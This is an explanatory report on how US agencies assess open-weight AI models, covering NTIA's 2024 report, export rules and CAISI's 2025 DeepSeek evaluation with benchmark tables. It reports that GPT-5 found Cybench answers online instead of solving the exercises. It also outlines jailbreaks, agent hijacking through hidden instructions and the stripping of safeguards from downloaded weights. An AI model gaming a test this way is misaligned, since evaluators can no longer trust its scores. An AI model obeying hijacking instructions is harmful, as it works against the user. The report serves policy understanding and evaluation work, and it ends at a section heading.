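# How the US government tracks whether new AI models are open and what they can do

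## What "open" means, and which officials check

When a company releases a new artificial intelligence (AI) model, US government officials try to find out whether outsiders can download it, on what terms, and what it can do compared with the best American models of the same date. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office within the Department of Commerce, does most of this work and publishes some of its findings. Most of its published assessments concern Chinese models that anyone can download.

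People who download an open model get a very large set of numbers called weights. The model uses them in a long chain of arithmetic that turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output. A computer sets the weights during training by running the model over enormous amounts of text and adjusting them little by little until the outputs improve. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) explains this in the report on open-weight models that it wrote in 2024 under a presidential order. The weights determine how a model behaves, although its architecture (the layout of the calculations) and its training data also affect how well it performs. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and change it.

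### Weights, code, data and licence

The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights on its own servers. People use the model through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send text to the model and get text back. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, usually from a hosting site such as Hugging Face.

Officials, journalists and the companies themselves often call such models "open-source", though the term strictly requires more. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the usual definition of open-source software, has a separate definition for AI. Version 1.0 says people must be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. To make these freedoms usable, the developer must supply the weights, the complete code for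 training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer need not publish data that it cannot share, but it must fully describe all of the data, including where it came from and how it was selected and filtered. The Initiative applies the same test to the phrase "open-source weights", so a company that posts only its weights does not meet the standard, however permissive the licence.

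A scientist who wants to know why a model behaves as it does needs the code and information about its training data. An official worried about misuse mostly needs to know whether the weights are public, since the weights and a modest amount of code are enough to run the model.

The label "open" does not cover several facts that can vary independently. An accurate record of a release would state whether the developer has released the weights and to whom, which version of the model they belong to, what the licence allows, and what code and data information came with them. NTIA pointed out that a developer may give weights only to vetted researchers, or release a model in stages so that problems can surface before access widens. Some licences forbid certain uses or limit redistribution. NTIA found such terms hard to enforce, so a restrictive licence may deter a cautious company but do little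 to stop a criminal.

It is easy to overlook which version of a model is open. A company can publish a base model and sell access to a customised one that it keeps to itself, so a test of the paid service would measure a model that nobody can download. The weights can also come out after the launch, as they did with Kimi K3, a Chinese model of summer 2026. Officials have to check each release because a company's past practice doesn't establish whether a new model is open. The Chinese technology group Baidu long kept its models closed, then began to release the weights of some of its flagship models, according to *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025), a policy brief on Chinese open-weight models from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI).

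### Why open weights limit what a government can do

A developer that has released weights cannot take them back. It can remove the files from Hugging Face, but people who already have copies can still share them. NTIA gave the example of the French company Mistral AI, which published its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central server from which anyone could remove it. NTIA also noted that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, whose operators can still be served with legal demands. This has become more important as models have grown larger. A government may be able to make such a model harder to offer as a service even if it cannot erase it.

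The developer also can't see what people do with an open model. On a closed service, it can see requests, suspend an account or answer an official's questions about a customer. Someone who runs downloaded weights on their own machines sends nothing back to the developer. This privacy is a large part of the appeal for a hospital or bank with confidential records, and NTIA counted it as a benefit. It also means that nobody can monitor for misuse the way the operator of a closed service can.

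Openness also affects safeguards, the measures that make a model refuse harmful requests. A developer can train refusals into the model itself, and a company running a service can add filters around it. Someone who downloads the weights doesn't get the filters and can alter the model to remove the trained refusals. The summary of NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) states that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust they are. NTIA acknowledged that users find ways past the safeguards of closed models too. But the operator of a closed service can fix a weakness for every user at once, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a better version and hope that people switch.

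A restriction on weights is therefore most effective before release, but evidence of danger tends to come later. NTIA noted that researchers mostly study models already on the market, so proof that a model is dangerous might appear only after it is public. This difficulty led to NTIA's 2024 recommendation to monitor open-weight models instead of restricting them.

Officials check for four reasons. First, they worry about misuse, since a model may help someone break into computer systems or make a biological or chemical weapon. Second, the US is competing with China, and the gap between the two countries' best models indicates which leads and by how much. Third, officials worry about dependence on foreign suppliers. Stanford HAI concluded that worldwide adoption of Chinese open-weight models may change which countries rely on whose technology. Fourth, the Trump administration appears to want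 American open models to flourish.

The evidence for that last motive is indirect. In August 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that a planned voluntary review of advanced models would exclude open ones, and *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) specified that the exemption covered those made by American companies. The exemption spares these companies a burden, but it also means that the review omits the only American models that can't be withdrawn after release.

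### What the tests measure

Officials learn what a model can do mainly by running benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) calls a benchmark "essentially a standardized test for AI". Benchmarks also share a weakness with standardized tests, because a model trained on the questions can score well without having the ability they are meant to measure. Evaluators therefore keep some benchmarks private, or "held out".

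DualChem, the subject of the FedScoop article, is one such test. Scale AI built it with CAISI, which chose the topic, using 600 expert-written questions about chemistry that has both harmless and dangerous uses. Scale ran about 30 leading models on it. They answered correctly about half the time, and the best scored roughly 67%. These scores measure capability, which doesn't indicate how good a model's safeguards are, or vice versa. Scale assessed safeguards separately by comparing how risky a model judged a question to be with whether it went on to answer. In most cases, a model that recognised a question as potentially dangerous answered it anyway.

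Evaluators test safeguards by attacking them. A jailbreak is a prompt that a user writes to make a model answer a request it would normally refuse. Agent hijacking targets models working as agents, which carry out tasks for a user by reading web pages, e-mails or files and acting on what they find. An attacker hides instructions in that material, and the agent follows them instead of the user's. The user is the victim of a hijacking, so it matters even to a company whose own staff would never misuse a model.

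### The offices and their roles

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency, and has had three names. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (3 June 2025) announced plans to turn the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The new name dropped "Safety", but FedScoop judged at the time that the office's main role was more or less the same and that it would go on evaluating what AI systems can do and where they are vulnerable.

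In late September 2026, an executive order told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" (SI) in place of "artificial intelligence", as *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) recounts. CAISI took its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The order gives "Super Intelligence" the meaning that federal law already gives "artificial intelligence", so an "SI system" in a NIST document is an AI system. Assessments from 2025 and the first half of 2026 carry the name CAISI.

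NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the office's web page, lists its duties. The office leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It assesses American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition. It also looks for backdoors and other covert behaviour in adversaries' systems. A standards agency would not ordinarily do much of this. Because the duties are so broad, one CAISI report may cover a model's hacking ability, its safeguards and its popularity with users.

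The office cannot compel anyone to take part, so companies that let it test unreleased models do so under voluntary agreements. It needs no agreement to test open-weight models, since its staff can download the weights like anyone else, which partly explains why so much of its published work is about foreign models. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* describes six small teams, including teams for cyber capabilities, chemistry and biology, and agent security, and one called Frontier Assessment that tracks American and foreign systems over time. None of the six was hiring at the end of September 2026.

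Other offices advise on policy or enforce the law. NTIA, also in the Commerce Department, advises the president on telecommunications and internet policy, and it published the 2024 report. A third Commerce office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, administers export controls, including the October 2022 limits on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The bureau doesn't need to test models to do this, but it has reason to follow CAISI's measurements of how far China lags, which bear on whether the controls are working. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy advises the president on technology, and NIST lists it among the agencies with which CAISI coordinates its evaluations.

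An executive order of June 2026 directs the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's signals intelligence service, to develop a classified benchmark with the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), according to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*. The NSA will use it to decide which new models count as "frontier" models, the most capable of their time. CISA, which helps defend civilian networks, also has defensive work under the order. ANSI's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026) mentions new security guidance and a clearinghouse for finding and repairing software flaws. In October 2026 President Trump added a task force on AI under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

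Committees of the House of Representatives question companies and officials but run no tests themselves. They also draft bills that could set rules on who may use a model, based on findings about it.

### Separate assessments instead of a register

No federal law or order now in force appears to require officials to keep a register of new AI models with each model's licence and capabilities. The government came closest to collecting such information routinely under President Biden's executive order of October 2023. According to *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*, by the law firm Linklaters, that order imposed testing and reporting requirements on developers, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

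The June 2026 order (Executive Order 14409, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) did not bring those requirements back. It rules out any new mandatory licence, clearance or permit for releasing a model, according to *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, a summary by the technology reseller Carahsoft. In August, the White House finalised the voluntary testing framework that followed the order, but it had not released the framework by September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

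Congress has come closer to listing AI models, but its measures sort them by who made them. The *No Adversarial AI Act*, a bill that Representative John Moolenaar introduced in June 2025, would require a federal procurement council to list all AI that foreign adversaries produce, for later publication. One provision that did pass, summarised in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, restricts government use of AI from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and from High Flyer, the investment firm behind it. Officials could not learn from either measure whether a model's weights are public or how well it performs.

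In practice, the public record is a series of separate reports on NIST's general news pages, where an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro is listed alongside semiconductor grants and a tool for planning evacuation routes. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), produced jointly with the British government's AI Security Institute, appeared there too. CAISI decides which models to test and how much to publish. Its Frontier Assessment team also writes briefings and memos for other parts of the government, so a model's absence from the NIST site may mean that CAISI never tested it, or that it shared the results only with officials.

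## 2023 to early 2025: a recommendation to monitor instead of restrict

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a broad order on AI with two provisions relevant to open models, on 30 October 2023. It required developers of the largest models to report to the Department of Commerce, and it required the department to advise the president on models whose weights anyone could download.

### What the 2023 order asked for

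President Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives the government powers over industry for national defence. The order (Federal Register, 2023) gave Commerce 90 days to start requiring information from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The term covered general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters (in practice, weights) that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or could easily be modified to do so. Examples included helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and automatically finding and exploiting software flaws. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards.

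Companies had to report their training plans and the security around them, who owned and held the model weights, and how those weights were protected. They also had to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers to find a system's flaws. Until NIST wrote guidance for these tests, companies had to report any they had run on certain dangers, including biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and a model's ability to copy itself.

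A definition based on dangerous abilities is hard to apply to a model that doesn't exist yet, so the order provisionally used the number of arithmetic operations performed in training instead. The reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of computing clusters with a capacity above 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report them. A cluster of that size, running at its theoretical maximum, would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10²⁶ operations.

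The threshold is practical because a company can count operations before anyone has tested the model. But the count doesn't show whether the model will be open. Companies did not have to report whether they planned to publish the weights, or under what licence, so an official who had read every report could still have been surprised by an open release. The required item on weights covered who possessed them and how they were protected, which suits a company that intends to keep them secret.

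For foreign developers, the order instead told Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer training a large model that might be useful for cyberattacks. The government would have learned who the customer was and that the training was taking place, but only if the developer rented computers from an American company.

The order called for a study of open models. It said that "widely available" weights, such as those posted on the internet, could bring substantial benefits to innovation but also substantial security risks, because users can remove the safeguards. It gave Commerce 270 days to consult the public and report to the president, and NTIA did the work.

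On 26 February 2024, NTIA published *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights* in the Federal Register. It noted that neither "openness" nor "wide availability" had an agreed definition. It asked what licences and distribution methods existed, and what voluntary or mandatory rules might suit models with widely available weights. The public had until 27 March to respond. NTIA received 332 comments and held two public events.

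The result was NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, published on 30 July 2024. NTIA kept the order's minimum size, which it interpreted as 10 billion parameters, and acknowledged the problems this caused. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with about 8 billion parameters, fell outside the definition, yet it beat the much larger Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks. Many text-to-image and text-to-video models are also too small to qualify, although people can use them to make deepfakes on a home computer.

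### Marginal risk

NTIA judged open models by their marginal risk, the danger that open weights add to what people can already do by other means. It counted a risk as marginal only if it exceeded the risk from closed models, the risk from other technology such as search engines, and the risk from open models already available. It applied the same test to benefits.

Suppose someone with no training in chemistry asks an open model how to make a nerve agent and gets a correct answer. If a search engine would have produced the same instructions, the model has added no danger. If a closed model would have given them after a simple jailbreak, the danger comes from AI models generally, and the open weights have added little. Open weights add risk to the extent that they make the answer easier to get or more useful, perhaps because the user can permanently remove the model's refusals or train it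 further on specialist chemistry data.

On the evidence of mid-2024, NTIA concluded that no model then available, open or closed, gave more help with such weapons than information already on the internet. It added that instructions may not be the main obstacle, since an attacker also needs materials, laboratory equipment and the skill to use them. NTIA expected that future models might be more dangerous, particularly if developers trained them on confidential or carefully selected weapons-related data, or if the models became much better at reasoning through many steps.

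The case of cyberattacks was less clear. Criminals could use open models to write malicious software or convincing fraudulent e-mails, and NTIA cited a report that Llama 2 may have helped attackers get employees' login details. But free hacking tools had existed for years, and attackers whose methods already worked might not bother to change them. NTIA thought that, in the near term, open weights might make the most difference to fraudulent e-mails and similar deception. It also worried that police might be unable to keep up with a much larger number of attacks.

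Comparing a new model with those already released makes sense because nobody can withdraw the old ones. But each release might be only slightly more dangerous than the last, and so look harmless on this test, while ten such releases could add up to a large change. NTIA partly anticipated this problem, warning that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model. To act on that warning, officials would need to compare new models with those available at a fixed earlier date as well as with their immediate predecessors.

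### Why NTIA rejected both a ban and inaction

Supporters of restricting open weights argued that it could keep dangerous tools, such as models trained on biological data, from people who might build weapons, and could stop rival countries from building on American work. NTIA replied mainly that nobody had shown the marginal risk to be large enough to justify restrictions. It also argued that a ban would make evidence of that risk harder to get, since much of what outside researchers know about AI models comes from models they can download and examine.

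There were also practical objections to restrictions. They might drive investment and skilled people to countries with looser rules, and the danger would remain if foreign developers kept publishing capable models. Some commenters argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights as speech, as some courts have held for open-source software. NTIA did not settle that question, but it would have mattered to any agency attempting a ban.

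Taking no action on open models, or actively promoting openness, would have burdened developers least, but NTIA objected that the government would then understand less about the risks and be less able to respond. If a developer released a model that created new biological or cyber threats, anyone from a foreign state to an amateur could use it, and the government would bear part of the cost of the damage.

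NTIA conceded that monitoring, the middle course, also had drawbacks. Companies might have to disclose trade secrets, the expense would burden small firms most, and a badly run programme could spend public money without reducing the risks much. NTIA also acknowledged that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively. Its recommendation therefore required more offices and staff than the government had.

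In the fact sheet it issued with the report, NTIA (2024) described its recommendations as supporting wide access to the key components of powerful models. It advised against restricting the open models available at the time but kept the option of restricting later ones.

### Collect, evaluate, act

The most important evidence was to come from closed models. NTIA expected open models to match the leading closed ones within months or years, so testing the best closed model would give early warning of what open models would soon be able to do. It recommended that the government encourage audits of these closed models and, where the law allowed, require them. The US AI Safety Institute (today's CAISI) was already planning to test leading models before and after release. NTIA also wanted officials to decide which open models should be tested before release and to publish the results as far as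 possible.

Officials would add research by federal agencies and outside scientists. For each danger, they would keep a file with one or more indicators, a threshold for each indicator, and a list of possible responses. Some indicators would be technical, such as an AI agent's ability to manipulate its surroundings. Others would concern society, such as how many people use a system or how easily they can buy the ingredients of a weapon.

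To evaluate this evidence, officials would compare the indicators with their thresholds and estimate what NTIA called the "policymaking runway", the time between a leading closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching it. When the runway is short, officials have little time to prepare and must decide quickly or not at all. CAISI would later publish similar estimates of the runway for Chinese models. To pick out the models that mattered, NTIA wanted officials to consider factors such as training data, the number of users and performance on tests, rather than rely on size or computing power alone.

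Restriction would be justified if an indicator crossed its threshold and the marginal risks then substantially outweighed the marginal benefits. The government could bar all public use of a model, or allow use through a developer's service but forbid publishing the weights. It could also leave the model unrestricted and reduce the risk in other ways, such as controlling physical materials or improving the filters that catch fraudulent e-mail.

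In an appendix, NTIA showed how such a decision might work for weapons. Officials would establish how much training a person needs to build a weapon with a model's help, and where that person can get the materials. The table lists NTIA's options for each combination. "Models" means restricting open weights and access to closed models of a certain class, "materials" means restricting the ingredients, and "customisation" means security controls on customers who use an API to train closed models further on sensitive data.

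| Source of materials | Average person | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet | Models, materials or customisation | Models, materials or customisation | Models, materials or customisation | Materials or customisation |
| Specialist supplier, no legal restrictions | Models, materials or customisation | Models, materials or customisation | Models or materials | Materials |
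| Specialist supplier, light rules | Models, materials or customisation | Models, materials or customisation | Models or materials | No action |
| Specialist supplier, strict rules | Models | Models | No action | No action |

In NTIA's grid, restricting models is never an option when only someone with a specialised doctorate could build the weapon. It is the only option when the law already strictly controls the materials and a person with little training could still build the weapon. NTIA meant the grid as an illustration and left the actual thresholds to specialists in each field. It described the kind of finding that would justify restriction but did not commit the government to act on any particular one.

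### Whether the warning would come in time

The biggest problem for this plan is that evidence of danger may come only after a model's release, as NTIA itself cautioned. NTIA's answer was to use the time before open models catch up with closed ones. This is reasonable as long as a closed model reaches the dangerous ability first, officials test that model promptly, and they can contact the open model's developer before it catches up.

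The most obvious difficulty is the time regulation takes. The government's one attempt to regulate weights in this period, the January 2025 export rule, followed about a year of study across several departments and gave exporters another four months to comply. If open models trail closed ones by only a few months, a process that long would finish after the open models' weights were public.

A dangerous open model might also appear with no similar closed model before it. NTIA pointed out that some tools for designing proteins or DNA had only hundreds of millions of parameters, far below the order's limit, and a university group might publish one even if no large company had built an equivalent. Users can also train an open model further after its release, so tests of a closed model may miss abilities added later to the open one.

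Even with good warning, officials need some way to stop a release. NTIA suggested that the government could require hosting platforms to keep restricted weights off their sites. This would not have worked for Mixtral 8x7B, which Mistral released by BitTorrent, because there was no host that officials could have ordered to refuse the file. Officials who watched only sites such as Hugging Face could also have missed the release until it was in the news, and by then anyone could have had a copy. Mistral is also a French company, and NTIA recognised that restrictions on weights would work only if other countries adopted similar ones.

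These problems suggest that NTIA's plan would have worked badly in the most important case, a dangerous model from a developer outside American control. NTIA may still have been right about the models of 2024, for which it had found little evidence of added danger.

### The export rule of January 2025

A week before President Biden left office, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued export rules that depended partly on whether a model was open. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) mostly covered advanced chips, but it also created the first US export control on model weights, classified as 4E091. Sending weights covered by 4E091 abroad, or transferring them within a foreign country, would require a licence unless an exception applied.

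The control covered closed-weight models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, the figure from the 2023 order. BIS would refuse applications by default, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). An exception allowed companies based in the US and certain allied countries to send closed weights to most countries not under an arms embargo. The rule also covered some closed weights produced abroad using advanced chips made with American technology.

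BIS was mainly worried about theft, because a thief can copy weights and send them anywhere in the world immediately. It also hoped that holding back the most advanced weights would give people time to understand the risks of each generation of models and develop protections, which resembles NTIA's argument about the runway. BIS put no new restrictions on API access, because foreign customers who use a model through an API never receive the weights.

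BIS required no licence for open-weight models, and cited NTIA's report in support. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that the rule also exempted the weights of closed models less powerful than the most advanced open one, even if they were trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Stopping foreign buyers from getting a closed model would have achieved little when a better one was free to download.

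As a result, a company might need a licence to place secret weights on a single foreign server, but could publish the same weights to the whole world, including China, without one. This was odd because BIS had justified the control partly by the danger that hostile states or non-experts would misuse advanced models, and publication does nothing to reduce that danger. BIS could still defend the exemption on the grounds that published weights can't be stolen and that NTIA had found no case for restricting publication. The exemption made most sense while open models stayed well behind the best closed ones.

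The rule would also have given officials a new reason to measure capability. To decide which closed models needed a licence, they would have had to identify the most advanced open model and check whether each closed model was weaker. They could not have done this by counting training operations, because a model trained with less computation can outperform one trained with more. The threshold would have risen with every stronger open release, exempting more closed models. If foreign open models counted, a Chinese company could have loosened an American export control by publishing the weights of a stronger model.

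### What ended in 2025 and what survived

President Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service. The revocation ended the duty to report large models, but the export rule stayed in place because BIS had issued it under a separate law, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule.

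In practice they never had to, because Commerce announced on 13 May that it was rescinding the rule and Under Secretary Jeffery Kessler told BIS officials not to enforce it, as Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reported. Commerce called the Biden administration's policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive".

The announcement did not repeal the rule. A year later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the rule was still legally in effect (*U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, 2026). Commerce had told GAO that it had only begun to rescind it. GAO also decided that the blanket refusal to enforce the rule was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters of chips and weights to keep checking their transactions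 against the unenforced rule, partly because the government has five years to bring a case.

BIS removed the control on weights in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The new rule mainly concerned Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres, and BIS (2026) did not mention weights when announcing it. The rule kept two parts of the 2025 rule, both about chips. Commerce never enforced the control on weights during the 22 months it was in the regulations.

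The new administration revoked the order that had commissioned NTIA's report, but kept to its advice not to restrict open models, and expressed support for them in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. NTIA's proposals for collecting evidence became harder to carry out, because they assumed that the government might compel developers to disclose information, and the only requirement for developers to do so no longer applied.

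## 2025: DeepSeek and the first published tests of Chinese models

When BIS issued its export rule in January 2025, American policy on AI and China aimed mostly to keep China from getting advanced chips and the secret weights of the best American models. The policy suggests that officials expected the chip controls to keep Chinese developers well behind. BIS's concern with theft makes sense if those developers couldn't build such models themselves, and NTIA's plan for early warning worked best if the leading closed models were American. Individual officials may have been less confident than these policies suggest.

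Later that month the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. GZERO Media's *Is DeepSeek the next US national security threat* attributed the shock in Washington to the fact that DeepSeek had apparently built a very good model with few advanced chips, after years of American limits on selling them to China. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group told GZERO that regulators had failed to foresee how the technology would develop. Jack Corrigan of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) thought the controls had pushed Chinese developers towards more efficient methods. If he was right, tighter controls might encourage more such methods. But R1 did not prove that the controls had failed, since DeepSeek might have built a better model with more chips.

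DeepSeek's free chatbot app quickly reached the top of the app store rankings, and people used it more than 800 million times in March alone, according to testimony to the House of Representatives by IFP, a think tank. Julia Stoyanovich, who also testified, compared how much DeepSeek and the developers of other leading models had disclosed about their research, models, evaluations and training data.

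Security firms began testing R1 within days. Axios' *DeepSeek's models are easier to manipulate than U.S. counterparts, research finds* (2025) reported three findings from the last week of January. Wiz found a DeepSeek database exposed online, containing users' chat histories and secret keys. Palo Alto Networks found it fairly easy to get DeepSeek to break its own rules and give tips on stealing data and writing fraudulent e-mails. Enkrypt AI found R1 four times more likely than OpenAI's o1 to write malware and other insecure code. The exposed database was a fault in DeepSeek's online service, so it could not affect someone who ran R1 on their own computer, but the weaknesses the other two firms found would be present wherever anyone ran the weights. Much of the later argument over CAISI's evaluation was about this difference between the service and the model.

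CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek* noted that NASA and the US Navy had told their staff not to use DeepSeek. By July the State and Commerce Departments were testing Chinese models. They asked the models a standard set of questions in Chinese and English and judged how closely the answers followed Beijing's official positions, according to a government memo described in Profit's *U.S. agencies evaluate censorship in Chinese language models* (2025). A State Department official said the government might publish the results to raise awareness of the problem.

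### The AI Action Plan

In his first weeks in office, President Trump had asked for a new AI plan within 180 days. In July the White House published that plan, *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), in which it encouraged open models and told CAISI to examine Chinese ones.

The White House gave commercial and scientific reasons for supporting open models. Start-ups can adapt them without depending on a single supplier, businesses and agencies can use them on data too sensitive to send to a vendor, and researchers need the weights for rigorous experiments. The strategic reason was that open models might become the standard in some industries and in academic research worldwide, so the country needed "leading open models founded on American values". Developers could still choose between an open and a closed release.

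The practical measures were modest. The government would help to create a financial market in computing power, so that start-ups and academics would not need long contracts with the big cloud companies, and it would give researchers more access to private companies' computers, models and data. NTIA, which a year earlier had been deciding whether to recommend restrictions on open models, would now bring people together to encourage small and medium-sized businesses to use them. *The White House's plan for open models*, in the newsletter Interconnects, describes this as a shift in federal policy. It describes NTIA's 2024 report as also favourable to open models, but with much less power to set the government's agenda.

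Three parts of the plan contained instructions for CAISI on Chinese models. In a section on free speech, the White House told it to study leading Chinese models and, "as appropriate", publish evaluations of their "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship". A section on national security included several of the duties now listed on CAISI's web page, such as checking adversaries' AI for backdoors (hidden ways for an outsider to control or misuse a system). In the same section, the White House asked CAISI to look for foreign influence that might come with the use of such AI in the American economy. The third instruction made CAISI one of several bodies that would collect and share intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects.

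For American models, by contrast, CAISI was to evaluate national security risks in partnership with the developers, partly because the models' dangers were "likely to be a preview" of what adversaries would soon have. This is close to NTIA's idea of using the best closed models as an early warning. The White House also wanted federal agencies to buy only from developers whose models were objective, and CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI* pointed out that President Trump issued an order on this the same day. The White House did not ask CAISI to test for American bias as it had for Chinese bias.

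### The DeepSeek evaluation: capability and cost

CAISI published its first evaluation under the plan on 30 September 2025, and NIST summarised the results in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. It was the first time a government agency had comprehensively compared DeepSeek's models with leading American ones, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1, a May update called R1-0528, and the newer V3.1 against OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. Of the American models, only gpt-oss is open-weight.

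CAISI used 19 benchmarks, 13 of which measured performance. Some were public, and others were private benchmarks CAISI had built with universities and other agencies. NIST reported that the best American model beat V3.1, the best of the DeepSeek models, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in cybersecurity and software engineering, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks.

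Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* (2025) reported that American models generally did better than DeepSeek's by 20 to 80%, and that OpenAI and Anthropic came out ahead in every test. The scores on eight of the benchmarks are less one-sided. CAISI published them in December 2025 along with its evaluation of a later Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking. Each score is the percentage of tasks the model solved.

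| Benchmark | What it tests | DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek R1-0528 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking | gpt-oss | Opus 4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | Exploiting software flaws | 26.7 | 36.0 | 36.7 | 50.5 | 42.2 | 66.7 | 65.6 |
| Cybench | Hacking exercises | 16.7 | 35.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 49.5 | 46.9 | 73.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing real software | 25.4 | 44.6 | 54.8 | 56.2 | 42.6 | 66.7 | 63.0 |
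| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | 87.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 | 89.3 | 85.5 | 90.2 | 89.8 |
| MMMLU | Knowledge in many languages | 82.7 | 81.9 | 82.2 | 83.2 | 77.7 | 83.8 | 87.7 |
| GPQA | Advanced science | 72.6 | 81.3 | 79.3 | 83.8 | 71.2 | 78.8 | 86.9 |
| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 75.0 | 87.6 | 86.2 | 93.1 | 82.3 | 82.2 | 91.8 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 58.3 | 73.3 | 77.6 | 84.3 | 72.9 | 66.7 | 91.9 |

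On SWE-bench Verified, Opus 4 scored 66.7% and V3.1 scored 54.8%. The difference is about 12 percentage points, but Opus 4 solved 22% more tasks, so NIST's "over 20%" is evidently a ratio. Calculated the same way, GPT-5's lead on Cybench is 84%. These two ratios account for the range in Tom's Hardware. The range holds for cybersecurity and software but not for general knowledge, since the best American model led V3.1 by barely one point on MMLU-Pro. V3.1 beat Opus 4 on both mathematics contests and, by half a point, on GPQA.

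The comparison with gpt-oss matters most for a policy of promoting American open models. DeepSeek's V3.1 scored higher than gpt-oss on six of these eight benchmarks and lower on the two for cybersecurity. Someone choosing between an American and a Chinese model to download therefore had good reason to pick the Chinese one, at least on general ability. NIST left this comparison out of its key findings, which compared V3.1 with the best American model of any kind.

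GPT-5's score on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, needs a small correction. In each of the benchmark's 40 exercises, a model working as an agent has to break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. In a separate review of how agents had solved such tasks, CAISI identified three cases in which GPT-5 found the answer online instead of doing the exercise, and none for R1 or R1-0528. Even if the three cases were all different Cybench exercises, removing them would reduce GPT-5's 33.5-point lead over V3.1 by at most 7.5 points.

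NIST reported that one American model, which Axios identified as GPT-5-mini, was 35% cheaper on average than V3.1 for similar performance across the 13 benchmarks. This surprised people because DeepSeek's list prices were low. But developers charge by the token, a short piece of text, and models use different numbers of tokens for the same job. A model that charges $1 per million tokens and needs three million for a task costs $3, while one that charges $2 per million and needs one million costs $2. Liz Ticong (2025) explained in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that CAISI counted the cost of whole tasks, including retries and software tools.

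This result is for GPT-5-mini and does not show that American models in general cost 35% less, as some press accounts claimed. It is also of little use to a company that plans to run V3.1 on its own machines, because the company would pay for hardware and electricity instead of tokens.

### How CAISI tested for hijacking

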